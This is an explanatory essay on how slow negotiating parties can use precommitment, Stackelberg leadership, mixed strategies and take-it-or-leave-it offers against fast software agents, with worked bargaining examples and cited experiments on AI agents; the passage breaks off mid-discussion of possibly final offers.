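# Precommitment as a defense for slow parties negotiating with fast adversaries

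## How speed shifts a negotiation and why commitment might offset it

Precommitment is the practice of giving up an option in advance, or making it less attractive to oneself, in order to change how someone else behaves. A buyer can precommit by signing away the authority to pay more than a certain price, and a government can do so by writing a sanction into law before anyone breaks the rule. The idea comes from the economics of bargaining and from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. More recently, it has been applied to negotiations in which a person, company or government faces a much faster opponent, such as software that can read an offer and reply within seconds.

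A slow party may do badly in a long exchange of offers and counter-offers with a side that replies many times faster. The proposed defense is to avoid that exchange. The slow party decides its terms or its responses beforehand, binds itself to them, and leaves the fast party to adapt. Few authors have written on exactly this question, and most of the evidence comes from bargaining models, pricing, laboratory games and recent experiments with AI agents. These results need some care when applied here.

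Suppose a buying office wants a contract that it values at 200. The seller negotiates through a software agent, and fulfilling the contract would cost the seller 100. Any price between 100 and 200 leaves both sides better off than no deal. Economists call the total gain from agreement the surplus, which is 100 here. They call the worst terms a party would accept its reservation value, which is a price of 200 for the office and 100 for the agent. The office takes 60 minutes to answer an offer, while the agent takes 1 minute.

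### Three kinds of speed

A party's reply time includes noticing what the other side has done, working out a reply, and changing its own terms. Suppose that, of the hour the office takes to answer the agent, ten minutes pass before anyone opens the message, thirty-five go to calculation and argument, and fifteen go to waiting for a manager to approve a new price. A phone alert would shorten only the first stage, and better software would shorten the calculation. The wait for approval depends on who has authority to change the price, so even excellent analysts would not shorten it.

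The same party can be fast in one respect and slow in another. A retailer may check a rival's prices every minute but reset its own once a week. Being slow to change terms is a handicap, but it also provides some commitment, because a party that visibly cannot revise its price until Friday is partly bound to that price until then. Being slow to notice or calculate has no such benefit.

The time a party takes to reply can also reveal private information. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) reports two-stage bargaining experiments in which buyers took longer to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more surplus. A seller who times the buyer could therefore estimate how much the buyer values the good, which gives the buyer a reason to disguise its timing. A software agent can easily log every delay. An office that spends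 most of its response time on approvals probably reveals less than a person replying at a screen, since much of its delay is unrelated to how tempting the offer was. If the office settled its reply in advance, the timing of that reply reveals nothing.

### What a slow reply costs

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of timed bargaining in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. The party receiving an offer either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer after a delay. The number of rounds is unlimited, earlier offers don't bind anyone, and both parties prefer a gain now to the same gain later. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this model and its extensions, and *Bargaining and Markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) covers the theory at book length with detailed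 proofs.

A party's best response is the action that gives it the most, given what the other party does. Rubinstein looked for a pair of plans that are best responses to each other at every point in the game, including points the parties never expect to reach. Game theorists call such a pair a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Bluffing is ruled out because each plan must describe what the party would want to do once the other side had refused, even if the party had announced that its last offer was final. Under his assumptions about time preference, Rubinstein proved that exactly one such equilibrium exists and that the parties agree at once. Delay therefore affects the terms only through what each side could expect if it refused.

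In the basic model both parties wait equally long between offers. To let the waits differ, write D_slow for the time that the slow party needs to make a counter-offer after refusing, D_fast for the time that the fast party needs, and r for the rate, the same for both, at which a gain loses value per minute of waiting. Set the surplus to 1. Let x be the slow party's share when it makes the offer, and y its share when the fast party does. Each proposer offers just enough to make refusal pointless:

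y = e^(−r·D_slow) · x

1 − x = e^(−r·D_fast) · (1 − y)

The first equation describes the slow party's choice. By refusing, it would wait D_slow and then get x, so it accepts anything worth at least x discounted over that wait. The second equation applies the same reasoning to the fast party. Substituting one into the other gives

x = (1 − e^(−r·D_fast)) / (1 − e^(−r·(D_slow + D_fast)))

For a very small number z, 1 − e^(−z) is almost exactly z. When both reply times are very short, r therefore cancels and the slow party's share tends to

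D_fast / (D_slow + D_fast)

This result is already known in different notation. Binmore and colleagues show that when two parties reply at equal intervals but differ in impatience, with discount rates ρ1 and ρ2, the first party's share tends to ρ2/(ρ1 + ρ2). Replying sixty times more slowly has the same effect as being sixty times more impatient.

The formula gives the buying office 1/61 of the surplus, or about 1.64 out of 100, at a price of about 198.36. At this split, each side loses the same amount by refusing. A refusal by the office delays its 1.64 by 60 minutes, a refusal by the agent delays its 98.36 by 1 minute, and share times delay is equal for both. The 60-minute delay holds up both parties, but it occurs only when the office refuses.

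| Slow party's reply time | Fast party's reply time | Slow party's share of 100 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 50.00 | 150.00 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 33.33 | 166.67 |
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 1.64 | 198.36 |
| 60 seconds | 1 second | 1.64 | 198.36 |
| 24 hours | 1 minute | 0.07 | 199.93 |

Making the first offer gives the office almost no advantage in this model, because the gap between x and y shrinks to zero as the delays shrink. Any significant gain from going first has to come from an offer that the office cannot revise.

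### How far to trust that number

A minute against a second gives the same 1.64 as an hour against a minute, because only the ratio of the delays matters, however short they are. This is a reason to doubt the result. At a discount rate of 10% a year, postponing the entire surplus of 100 by an hour costs about 0.001, and no real buying office would give up 48 to avoid that loss. The office in the model does so because both parties reason with perfect consistency through an endless series of possible refusals.

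The result also needs money to be finely divisible. Binmore and colleagues show that if the parties can split a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay costs less than 1% of what is at stake, any division can be an equilibrium. The running example has the same problem when priced in dollars and cents, because an hour's delay costs the office at most about a tenth of a cent. In the survey's judgment, people usually measure money more finely than their own patience, which would preserve the result. That seems harder to defend when a round lasts minutes.

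The parties' reason for settling matters even more. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two motives, impatience and the risk that talks break down. In the breakdown version, each refusal has some probability of ending the talks. If that probability is the same however long the reply takes, slowness stops mattering and the office and the agent split the surplus about equally. Even a small risk is enough, since adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of breakdown per refusal to the 10% discount rate raises the office's share from 1.6 to about 49.7. If the risk grows with the time spent waiting, as when a budget might lapse on any given day, the ratio of 60 to 1 returns.

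The office does worse under other assumptions. Suppose waiting costs each party a flat sum per minute, whatever the size of its share. Under Rubinstein's result for fixed costs, the party with the lower cost per minute then gets the whole surplus if it makes the first offer, and nearly all of it if it does not.

A slow party loses less if it has a good enough alternative deal. The model above has no outside option, meaning another deal that a party could take by walking away. Adding one changes nothing if it is worth less than what bargaining would yield. If it is worth more, its owner gets exactly what the option is worth and the other side keeps the rest. An office with a second supplier at 170 can count on a gain of 30, so the agent has to come down from 198.36 to 170, and the office's slow replies no longer determine the price. A second supplier at 199 would make no difference. The survey's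 version assumes that a party hears an offer before it walks out. Avner Shaked found that if a party can instead leave just after the other side has refused, as in fast markets where traders deal by telephone, the game has several equilibria, and a threat that an offer is final affects the outcome in some of them but not in others.

Finally, both parties in the model know everything relevant. A real agent does not know that the office values the contract at 200, so it cannot compute an offer of 198.36, and if it guesses 205, the office will refuse. Economists have used this kind of private information to explain why sensible bargainers sometimes fail to agree. None of these changes makes slow replies an advantage, but they mean that the figure of 1.6 is an illustration of the mechanism rather than a prediction of an actual price.

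### What experiments with AI agents measured

A direct test would pair a slow bargainer with a fast one and vary the difference in speed. The closest available experiments did not do this. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people, agents built on large language models (programs trained to produce text) and purpose-built statistical agents play the same trading game with coloured chips. In the version of medium difficulty, people realised 59% of the greatest possible surplus and language-model agents realised 62%. But players took turns in a fixed order, so deciding in a second gave no advantage over deciding in a minute, and every group contained only one kind of player, so no person faced a machine.

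Speed mattered in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University. Each customer had a buying agent and each business had a selling agent, all running on language models. A buying agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals and pay. The customers wanted Mexican food or a building contractor. All the data were synthetic, with 33 customers and 99 businesses in the smaller market and 100 customers and 300 businesses in the larger. The researchers counted a purchase as a success only if it met all the customer's requirements, and they instructed the buying agents to find the lowest price among the businesses that met them.

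The buying agents mostly took the first proposal they received. Across models, first proposals won between 60% and 100% of the time and third proposals almost never did. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as an advantage of 10 to 30 times for the quickest responder. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1, shopping for contractors, was the least biased, but it still picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The order of search results mattered far less than the order of proposals. Given three identical businesses, the stronger models chose each about equally often.

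In this market, rival sellers race to win the same buyer, so the tenfold advantage has no bearing on how two parties bargaining over one contract would divide a surplus. The selection rates also record only the order of arrival, so they do not show how much cheaper a late proposal would have to be to win. No participant in the simulation learned from one purchase to the next. The finding still matters to a slow seller, who may lose the sale before the buyer compares prices. A buyer could probably remove much of the effect by committing in advance to collect proposals until a set time and only then compare them.

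### Gaining by giving up choices

An office that cannot reply faster can still improve its position by limiting in advance what it can pay. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by limiting its own choices. If the office is free to pay anything up to 200, the agent can hold out for 198 and expect to get it. But if the agent knows that the office cannot pay more than 150, it has to choose between 150 and no sale, and selling at 150 leaves it 50 better off. The limit helps the office because it removes the ability to accept a bad price, which the agent had been exploiting.

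The office could commit to paying no more than 150 by lodging a deposit of 60 with a third party and forfeiting it if it pays more. Paying 151 would then leave the office with 200 − 151 − 60, a loss of 11, so it would prefer no contract. Any deposit above 50 works, because 50 is the most the office could gain by giving in. The deposit raises the office's share from 1.6 to 50. The office's reply time no longer matters, because it has no further reply to make, however many counter-offers the agent sends. How much further the office could push the price towards the agent's cost of 100 is a question about take-it-or-leave-it terms.

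The deposit is a commitment (also called a precommitment), meaning a step taken now that removes a later choice or attaches a penalty to it. Binmore and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the party must be unable to revise the constraint. The looser definition suits this subject better because companies and governments can nearly always back out of something if they accept the penalty.

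A commitment is unconditional if it fixes an action whatever the other side does, like the office's ceiling of 150. It is conditional if it fixes a rule for how the action depends on what the other side does. Threats and promises are conditional commitments only if something binds the speaker to carry them out. In a threat, the action is one the other side dislikes, such as the office buying nothing from a seller for a year if the agent alters the contract after agreement. In a promise, it is one the other side welcomes, such as a renewal if the seller delivers by June.

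Committing first also changes the order of play. The leader fixes its action where the follower can see it, and the follower then chooses its best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets this way in the 1930s. A fast party is well suited to the follower's role, and its skill at calculation can help the leader, because an agent that reliably finds its best response will take 150 over nothing.

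The two halves of the argument rest on conflicting assumptions. Rubinstein's model produces the share of 1.6 on the assumption that nobody can commit to anything. The survey adopts that assumption deliberately, following Schelling, who stressed how hard it is to make a genuine commitment to a final offer. The remedy assumes that the office can commit and that the agent cannot or has not yet done so. If the agent has already committed to 190, the office's best response is to pay 190, and if both can commit, each has a reason to commit first. Commitment therefore makes up for slowness only if six conditions all hold.

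### The six conditions

1. Moving first pays in this game. It does when the office names a price for a contract. It does not in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where a player who shows a hand early loses.

2. The slow party can choose good terms or responses from what it knows beforehand. A ceiling of 150 is sensible if the seller's cost is 100. If the cost is really 160, the same ceiling destroys a deal that would have been worth 40 to the two sides together.

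3. The other side sees the commitment and believes it. A deposit that the agent has never heard of changes nothing about the agent's offers, and the office is then stuck with a restriction that brings it no benefit.

4. The other side has not bound itself first. Software that can sign, publish or lock in terms within a minute may finish before the office has called its meeting.

5. The other side's best answer is to deal on the terms and not around them. An agent facing a ceiling of 150 might accept the price and cut the quality, or split the contract into two purchases of 95 each.

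6. The terms still fit when the time comes to apply them. The office may set its ceiling in January and meet the agent in June, and by then the seller's cost, or the office's need for the contract, may have changed.

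## When moving first helps the slower party

The first of the six conditions is that moving first helps in the game at hand. A large gap in speed is enough to make the slow party the leader, even if it has signed nothing. Since the buying office needs an hour to change its terms and the seller's agent needs a minute, the agent gets about sixty chances to adjust to each position the office takes. The agent has probably found its best response after the first few, and the office faces that response for the rest of the hour. In effect, when the office chooses its terms, it also chooses the agent's reply. Depending on the game, this can be a strong position or a very weak one.

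### How a speed gap sets the order of play

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues proved a version of this argument in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021). They study decision rules that people try to game. For example, when a bank lends by credit score, applicants may open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier work assumed that the bank leads and the applicants follow. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn and divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side moves once, and then the faster side moves τ times.

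If the bank is slower, its average loss approaches the lowest it could reach by moving first, given that applicants then make their best response. If the applicants are slower, play approaches the best outcome they could get by moving first, with the bank retraining its rule after each of their moves.

The theorems assume that each side has exactly one best response to every action and that each order of play has exactly one equilibrium. They also assume that the applicants are no-regret learners, so over many rounds their average result approaches what the best single action would have given them. When the applicants are the slower side, they judge an action by its result after the bank has reacted. When the bank is slower, its loss after the applicants respond must also be convex, so that a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. A faster bank has to reach its best response within each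 epoch.

Both theorems describe a limit in which τ grows without bound, but a finite gap is sometimes enough. Zrnic and colleagues show that a slower bank learns at the same rate with a fixed τ if the applicants improve by steady steps on a sufficiently curved loss and start each epoch where the last one ended. If the two curvature constants differ by a factor of ten and the steps are close to the largest allowed, their formula requires about 22 moves per epoch. An agent that moves sixty times for each move of the office would meet that requirement.

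The number of slow moves is a bigger obstacle. In the bound for the slower bank, the average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving the loss takes sixteen times as many epochs. The simulations ran for 50,000 epochs, and an office that revises its terms weekly would need about 960 years to make that many revisions. The bound is a worst case, and an office with some knowledge of its supplier should do much better. Still, a slow party can't expect to find good terms by trial and error, and has to work out the other side's likely reply from what it already knows.

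Slow groups of people sometimes lead fast software in practice. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers, observed by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage and raise fares, and then came back online. The plan worked because the algorithm reacted quickly and predictably.

### A slow party still has to play as a leader

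Being slow makes a party the leader but doesn't make it choose well. In the game economists usually use to introduce leadership, two firms choose how much of the same good to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus their total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 40, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600.

Now suppose one firm is slow and the other always settles on its best response, which is (120 − q)/2 when the slow firm produces q. If the slow firm produces 60, the fast firm cuts back to 30, and the price falls to 30. The slow firm earns 1,800 and the fast firm 900. Moving first gains the leader 200 and costs the follower 700. Either firm would rather lead, so they can end up competing to be the slower one.

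But suppose that at each review the slow firm treats the rival's last output as fixed and picks its best response. It starts at 60, sees the rival at 30, and cuts to 45. The rival rises to 37.5, the slow firm cuts again to 41.25, and both firms drift back to an output of 40 and a profit of 1,600, so the slow firm gains nothing from the speed gap in the long run.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, build the missing foresight into the leader's learning rule. Both players adjust in every round, but the leader's steps become vanishingly small compared with the follower's. To the follower, the leader looks almost still. To the leader, the follower seems always to have finished adjusting. Write f for the leader's result, x for its action and r(x) for the follower's best response to x. The leader then adjusts x in proportion to

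∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂r · r′(x)

The first term is the direct effect of changing x, and the second is the effect through the follower's reaction. In the quantity game, the direct effect is 120 − 2q minus the rival's output. The rival cuts half a unit for every unit the leader adds, so the second term is +q/2. With the rival at its best response, the leader's output is 40 if the first term alone is set to zero and 60 if the sum is.

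Fiez and colleagues prove that this two-speed process converges to a stable point if payoffs are smooth, random errors average out, the follower settles on one reply to each leader action, and the leader's adjustment has a single stable resting point. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the stable point is a Stackelberg equilibrium, at least locally. In other games, the process can also settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

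These results assume that the fast party responds honestly to each position. An agent that knows the office learns from its replies might refuse a price it would otherwise accept, so that the office offers more next time. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader facing this kind of fully strategic follower can still improve its results on average by learning, although a well-known result from dynamic pricing had suggested otherwise. A slow party can also avoid the problem by not learning during the game, because the agent gains nothing by pretending if the office won't change its terms in response. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that a no-regret learner facing a leader who plays the same strategy in every round converges to its best response to that strategy.

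### When the follower gains more

Price competition reverses part of the quantity result. Suppose each of two firms sells 1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (its rival's price), again without costs. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 0.75. A firm's best response to a rival's price p is (2 + p)/3, so when the leader raises its price, the follower raises its own. The leader earns the most by charging about 1.14. The follower then charges about 1.05 and earns 0.82, while the leader earns 0.76.

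Committing therefore raises the slow firm's profit by about 1.6% and the fast firm's by almost 10%, compared with simultaneous play. The slow firm would earn even more in its rival's position.

The two games differ because the follower responds to the leader in opposite directions. Economists call actions strategic substitutes if an increase by one side makes the other want to decrease its own, as with quantities, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to increase its own, as with these prices. An aggressive leader makes the follower retreat when actions are substitutes, but when they are complements, the leader gains by being mild, and the follower can take advantage of that.

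Online shops show a similar pattern. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy drugs at five US online retailers from 2018 and 2019. Each retailer changed prices at regular intervals, but some did so far more often than others. The faster retailers reacted quickly to the slower ones' changes and had consistently lower prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, explains that unequal pricing frequencies in effect give the slower firm a short-term commitment, which lets it act as a leader. The lower prices are consistent with fast followers undercutting slow leaders, but the faster retailers might also have had lower costs, and price data alone are not enough to determine who earned more. The advantage can shift if the fast firm binds itself to a rule first, a case that Brown and MacKay model in *Algorithmic Coercion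 with Faster Pricing*.

In some games both sides want the slow party to lead. Zrnic and colleagues analyze a case where a decision-maker predicts an outcome from people's measured features, and the people can shift those features by up to a distance B. If B is 2 and the people lead rather than follow, their average predicted score rises by 0.5 instead of 0.4 (in units set by the strength of the true relationship), and the decision-maker's avoidable error is 0.25 instead of 0.40. The people shift their features as far as they can when they follow, but hold back when they lead because they foresee that a rule retrained on heavily distorted data would give those features less weight. The model treats the whole population as one player, though, and separate applicants might each be tempted to shift further.

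In some markets, even a firm whose software has no foresight can earn slightly more by learning more slowly than its rival. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose algorithms start at a high price and gradually learn to undercut. Each firm earns 8 when both prices are high and loses 1 when both are low. If only one firm undercuts, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. If both algorithms start with a 90% chance of setting the high price and the rival's learning rate is fixed at 1, a firm does best with a rate of about 0.91, because learning faster would also speed up the rival's price cuts.

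That firm chooses to be 9% slower, which is far less than sixty times slower. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that learning faster is always better if undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one. This doesn't contradict the quantity game, where substitutes favour the leader, because a slow algorithm in their model keeps drifting towards the low price, whereas the firm that produces 60 has chosen that quantity and keeps to it.

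### Games that punish a known action

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Suppose the slow party wins 1 if the sides match and the fast party wins 1 if they differ. If the fast party knows that the slow party will show heads, it shows tails and wins every time. Zrnic and colleagues point out that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game, and is strictly better when no pair of fixed actions forms an equilibrium.

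Games like this one occur in negotiations and contracts. Suppose the buying office only has time to audit either the labour costs or the material costs on each invoice. If it always audits labour, the agent will inflate the material costs.

A mixed commitment removes the disadvantage. The slow party commits to showing heads half the time and lets a random draw decide each round. The fast party knows the probabilities but not the draw, so its two replies are equally good and both sides average zero. If the slow party showed heads 60% of the time, the fast party would always show tails, and the slow party would lose an average of 0.2 per round. Security planners randomise patrols for the same reason.

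The draw has to stay hidden until the fast party has replied, because a slow party can't quickly replace a draw that has been seen. Suppose the slow party draws once an hour and must leave its coin on the table, while the fast party sees the coin after a minute and can change its own at once. The 50/50 draw then protects the slow party only for the first minute, and the slow party loses for the remaining fifty-nine. The office can avoid this by drawing separately for each invoice after the agent has submitted it.

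### Committing to probabilities

A mixed commitment can also earn more than a commitment to any fixed action. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a small game that could describe an order for parts. The office chooses how many parts to order, and the seller chooses how large a production line to set up. In each cell, the first number is the office's gain and the second is the seller's.

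| | Seller sets up a small line | Seller sets up a large line |
|---|---|---|
| Office places a small order | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Office places a large order | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A small order is better for the office whichever line the seller sets up. The seller can see this and sets up a small line, so both get 1. If the office commits to a large order, the seller sets up a large line and the office gets 2.

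The office does even better if it commits to place a large order with probability 51% and a small one with probability 49%. The seller then averages 0.51 from the large line and 0.49 from the small one, so it chooses the large line. The office averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities approach 50/50, the office's average approaches 2.5, and it reaches 2.5 at exactly 50/50 if the seller, now indifferent, still picks the large line.

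Tossing a coin to decide which order to announce would not have the same effect because, as Conitzer explains, the seller would see the result before choosing. The office would get 1 after one announcement and 2 after the other, an average of 1.5.

The gain comes partly at the seller's expense, since the seller gets about 0.5 instead of 1. A seller in a real negotiation could walk away. If it could earn 0.75 elsewhere, the office would have to raise the probability of a large order to 75%, and the office's average would fall to 2.25, which is still better than it would get with any fixed order.

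von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that this kind of leadership does not hurt in two-player games. If the leader can commit to any probabilities and the follower then plays a best response, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as in the simultaneous game. The reason is simple in the usual case. The leader can always commit to the probabilities it would have used in a simultaneous equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium action is still a best response to them, so the leader gets at least its old payoff if the follower chooses that action.

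The argument depends on how the follower breaks ties. The leader can usually get the choice it wants by shifting its probabilities slightly, as the office does by moving from 50% to 51%. This fails when the follower is indifferent whatever the leader does. Suppose the seller earns the same from two couriers and only the office cares which one the seller uses. No order size will give the seller a reason to pick the courier the office prefers. The theorem therefore compares the leader's worst payoff from moving first with its worst equilibrium payoff when both sides move at once, and does the same for the best payoffs.

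If a leader assumes ties will be broken in its favor, its loss when they aren't can be arbitrarily large, according to *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018). In the parts game, an office that commits to exactly 50/50 gets 0.5 if the seller picks the small line, half of what it would have gotten without committing.

Small errors about the seller's payoffs do similar damage. If a large order on a large line is worth 0.8 to the seller instead of 1, a commitment to 51% is no longer enough, the seller sets up the small line, and the office gets 0.49. A commitment to 60% would have worked in both cases and given the office 2.4, only 0.1 less than the theoretical maximum.

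The theorem compares leading with simultaneous play, so it does not guarantee that leading beats following. Nor does it show that committing to a fixed action helps, and in matching pennies it hurts. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) covers two-player games with a finite list of actions and no built-in ties. It shows that if the leader's best commitment, mixed ones included, is a fixed action, then that action and the follower's reply are already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If they were not, the leader could do better by shifting a little probability towards the action it would prefer given that reply, without changing the reply. The leader therefore has to mix to beat every equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This restriction does not apply to the quantity game, because output varies continuously and the follower's reply shifts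 with every small change.

### Finding the best commitment

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a practical method for finding the best mixed commitment when the leader knows both sides' payoffs. For each action the follower could take, the leader finds the probabilities that maximise its own payoff while making that action a best response for the follower. Each of these is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. The leader then commits to the probabilities from the program that gives it the highest payoff.

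The parts game needs two programs, one for each line the seller might choose. Both maximize the office's payoff over q, the probability of a large order. When q is at most 0.5, the seller prefers the small line and the office gets 1 − q, which is at most 1, at q = 0. When q is at least 0.5, the seller prefers the large line and the office gets 3 − q, which is at most 2.5, at q = 0.5. Since 2.5 is higher, the office should commit to q = 0.5, or slightly more to break the tie.

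*Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, later merged the separate programs into one. The merged program gives an easy proof of another part of von Stengel and Zamir's theorem, which is that the leader gets at least as much by committing as in any equilibrium where a trusted third party privately recommends an action to each side.

The method is fast if the follower has a manageable number of actions and the leader knows what each one is worth to the follower. Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that the problem becomes computationally hard when the follower may be one of several types with different payoffs. An office facing an unfamiliar agent has this harder problem, but it can still compare the options by hand if there are only a few types and actions.

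### A test for a new game

A slow party can check the first condition with rough numbers before it spends anything on binding itself.

1. List what each side can do and what each combination is worth to both. Work out what the slow party would get if nobody committed.

2. For each action the slow party could fix and show, find the fast party's best response and what it leaves the slow party. If the best of these results beats the figure from step 1, a fixed commitment pays.

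3. If the fast party gains from knowing the action, try probabilities instead. Count the result only if the draw can stay hidden until the fast party has replied.

4. Repeat the calculation with the fast party's payoffs somewhat wrong and with ties going against the slow party. If the gain disappears, choose a commitment with more margin.

5. Ask whether the slow party would want to change its action once it had seen the reply. The firm that produces 60 would: with its rival at 30, it could cut to 45 and earn 2,025. Its slowness holds it in place only until its next review, so it needs something more binding to keep the gain.

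6. Work out what the slow party would get as follower. If that is more, it should invite the fast party to commit first. Merely waiting is not enough, because a fast party that can still revise its action has not taken the lead.

The buying office's contract passes this test. A ceiling of 150, backed by the deposit, leaves the office far better off than bargaining without a commitment or responding to an agent already committed to 190. The office's gain is also the same for any agent's cost up to 150. The office should therefore try to move first. A fixed price limit is enough, because the agent can't use its knowledge of the limit against the office when they are negotiating only over price.

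## Take-it-or-leave-it terms

The office's ceiling of 150 was cautious. If the office knows that the contract costs the seller 100, it can offer 101 and bind itself to make no other offer. The agent's best response is then to accept, since it gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. The office keeps 99 of the surplus of 100, compared with the 1.6 that the gap in reply times had left it. A deposit of 99 would hold the office to this offer, while 60 was enough for the ceiling of 150.

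Economists call this the ultimatum game. One party proposes a division, the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. The office gets 99 only if it knows the seller's cost and the agent accepts any gain, however small. Neither assumption is safe. Knowing the seller's cost falls under the second of the six conditions, that the slow party can choose good terms from what it knows beforehand.

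### Making an offer without knowing the cost

Suppose the office knows only that the seller's cost lies somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The seller accepts an offer of p if its cost is below p, which happens with probability (p − 100)/100, and the office then gains 200 − p. The office's expected gain is

(200 − p)(p − 100)/100

This is largest at a price of 150. The seller accepts half the time and the office expects 25.

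| Final offer | Chance of acceptance | Office's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20% | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| 140 | 40% | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| 150 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 160 | 60% | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| 180 | 80% | 16 | 32 | 2 |

The average surplus is 50. If the office knew each seller's cost, it would offer slightly more than that cost and keep almost all of the 50. Because it doesn't know, it gains only about half as much. On average, 12.5 of the surplus is also lost because some sellers refuse 150 when a higher price would suit both sides. For example, a seller with a cost of 170 refuses 150 but would accept 185, which would also suit the office.

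An expected gain of 25 is still far better than slow haggling, where a 1/61 share of an average surplus of 50 would be about 0.8. The office also doesn't need to find the best offer exactly, because missing it by 10 in either direction costs only 1. Offering too much costs the office no more than offering too little by the same amount, and it wastes much less surplus.

### Why holding firm beats haggling

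The office wouldn't increase its average gain by starting low and coming up if the seller refuses, although this could recover lost trades. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) proved this in *Optimal Selling Strategies* for the same problem with the roles of buyer and seller exchanged. In their model, a seller meets buyers one at a time without knowing what each would pay. The seller can commit to any strategy, including random price cuts and rules for answering the buyer's bids, and each buyer knows the strategy. If both sides care only about their average gain, the seller's best strategy is to quote each buyer a single price and refuse to discuss it.

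Suppose the office commits to offer 140 and, if the seller refuses, to toss a coin. On heads it offers 160, and on tails it walks away. If every seller with a cost below 140 took the first offer, the office's expected gain would be 28, which is better than 25. But a seller with a cost of 130 gains 10 by accepting 140 and an average of 15 by waiting for the coin. Only sellers with costs below 120 accept at once, so the office's expected gain is 20.

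A low-cost seller can always imitate a high-cost one, so any method the office uses to trade with high-cost sellers raises the amount it must leave to low-cost ones. If costs are spread evenly, trading with a seller whose cost is c creates a surplus of 200 − c but requires the office to give an extra c − 100 to sellers with lower costs. The net benefit is 300 − 2c, which is positive when c is below 150 and negative when it is above. The office should therefore always trade with sellers whose costs are below 150 and never with the others, which it can do by making a single offer of 150.

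The office gains even more from holding firm if it can approach other suppliers. Riley and Zeckhauser's formulas, applied to this example, give a best offer of 150 to the last available supplier. If each approach costs the office 1 and many suppliers remain, the best offer falls to about 110. Only one supplier in ten accepts it, but the office expects to keep about 80 after paying for the search. This assumes that the suppliers' costs are independent. If there are few suppliers, the office may also gain from going back to one that refused earlier. In one of Riley and Zeckhauser's examples with two buyers, the option to return to an earlier buyer raises the seller's expected profit from 44/64 to 47/64.

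The model does not include the time spent haggling. Riley and Zeckhauser note that haggling would be even less profitable if it took every buyer the same amount of time, but they leave out the case where the time differs between buyers. An office that needs an hour for each reply has its own reason to avoid extra rounds.

The result fails if the other side dislikes risk. A seller that takes any sure gain over a gamble would accept 140 whenever its cost allowed, and the office would get the 28 it had hoped for from the coin toss. *When to Haggle* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2001) shows that a seller facing a risk-averse buyer should make a second offer with some probability below one. The same holds whether the parties haggle over price, quality or both.

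Software may fit the risk-neutral case better than people do. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models choices between a sure sum and a gamble. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, a small model, almost always picked the option with the higher average payoff. When the researchers prompted it to act afraid, it stopped gambling. An office can't assume that an unfamiliar agent is risk-neutral, since the agent's operator may have told it to be cautious.

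### An offer that the office can improve later

Riley and Zeckhauser assume that a refusal ends the negotiation. They suggest that large stores with reputations can hold to this and so post fixed prices, while the owner of a country antique shop, who may never see the customer again, has to haggle. Announcing that an offer is final doesn't prevent the bidder from raising it later. *Possibly Final Offers* describes a takeover in which the bidder firmly announced a final offer, then raised its payment in shares by another 10%.

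Suppose the office offers 150 and the seller refuses. The office infers that the seller's cost is above 150, and if it could make only one more offer, its best would be 175. A seller with a cost of 140 can predict this. It would gain 10 by accepting 150 and 35 by waiting for 175, so it also refuses. The prospect of a higher second offer thus leads some sellers to refuse a first offer they would otherwise accept.

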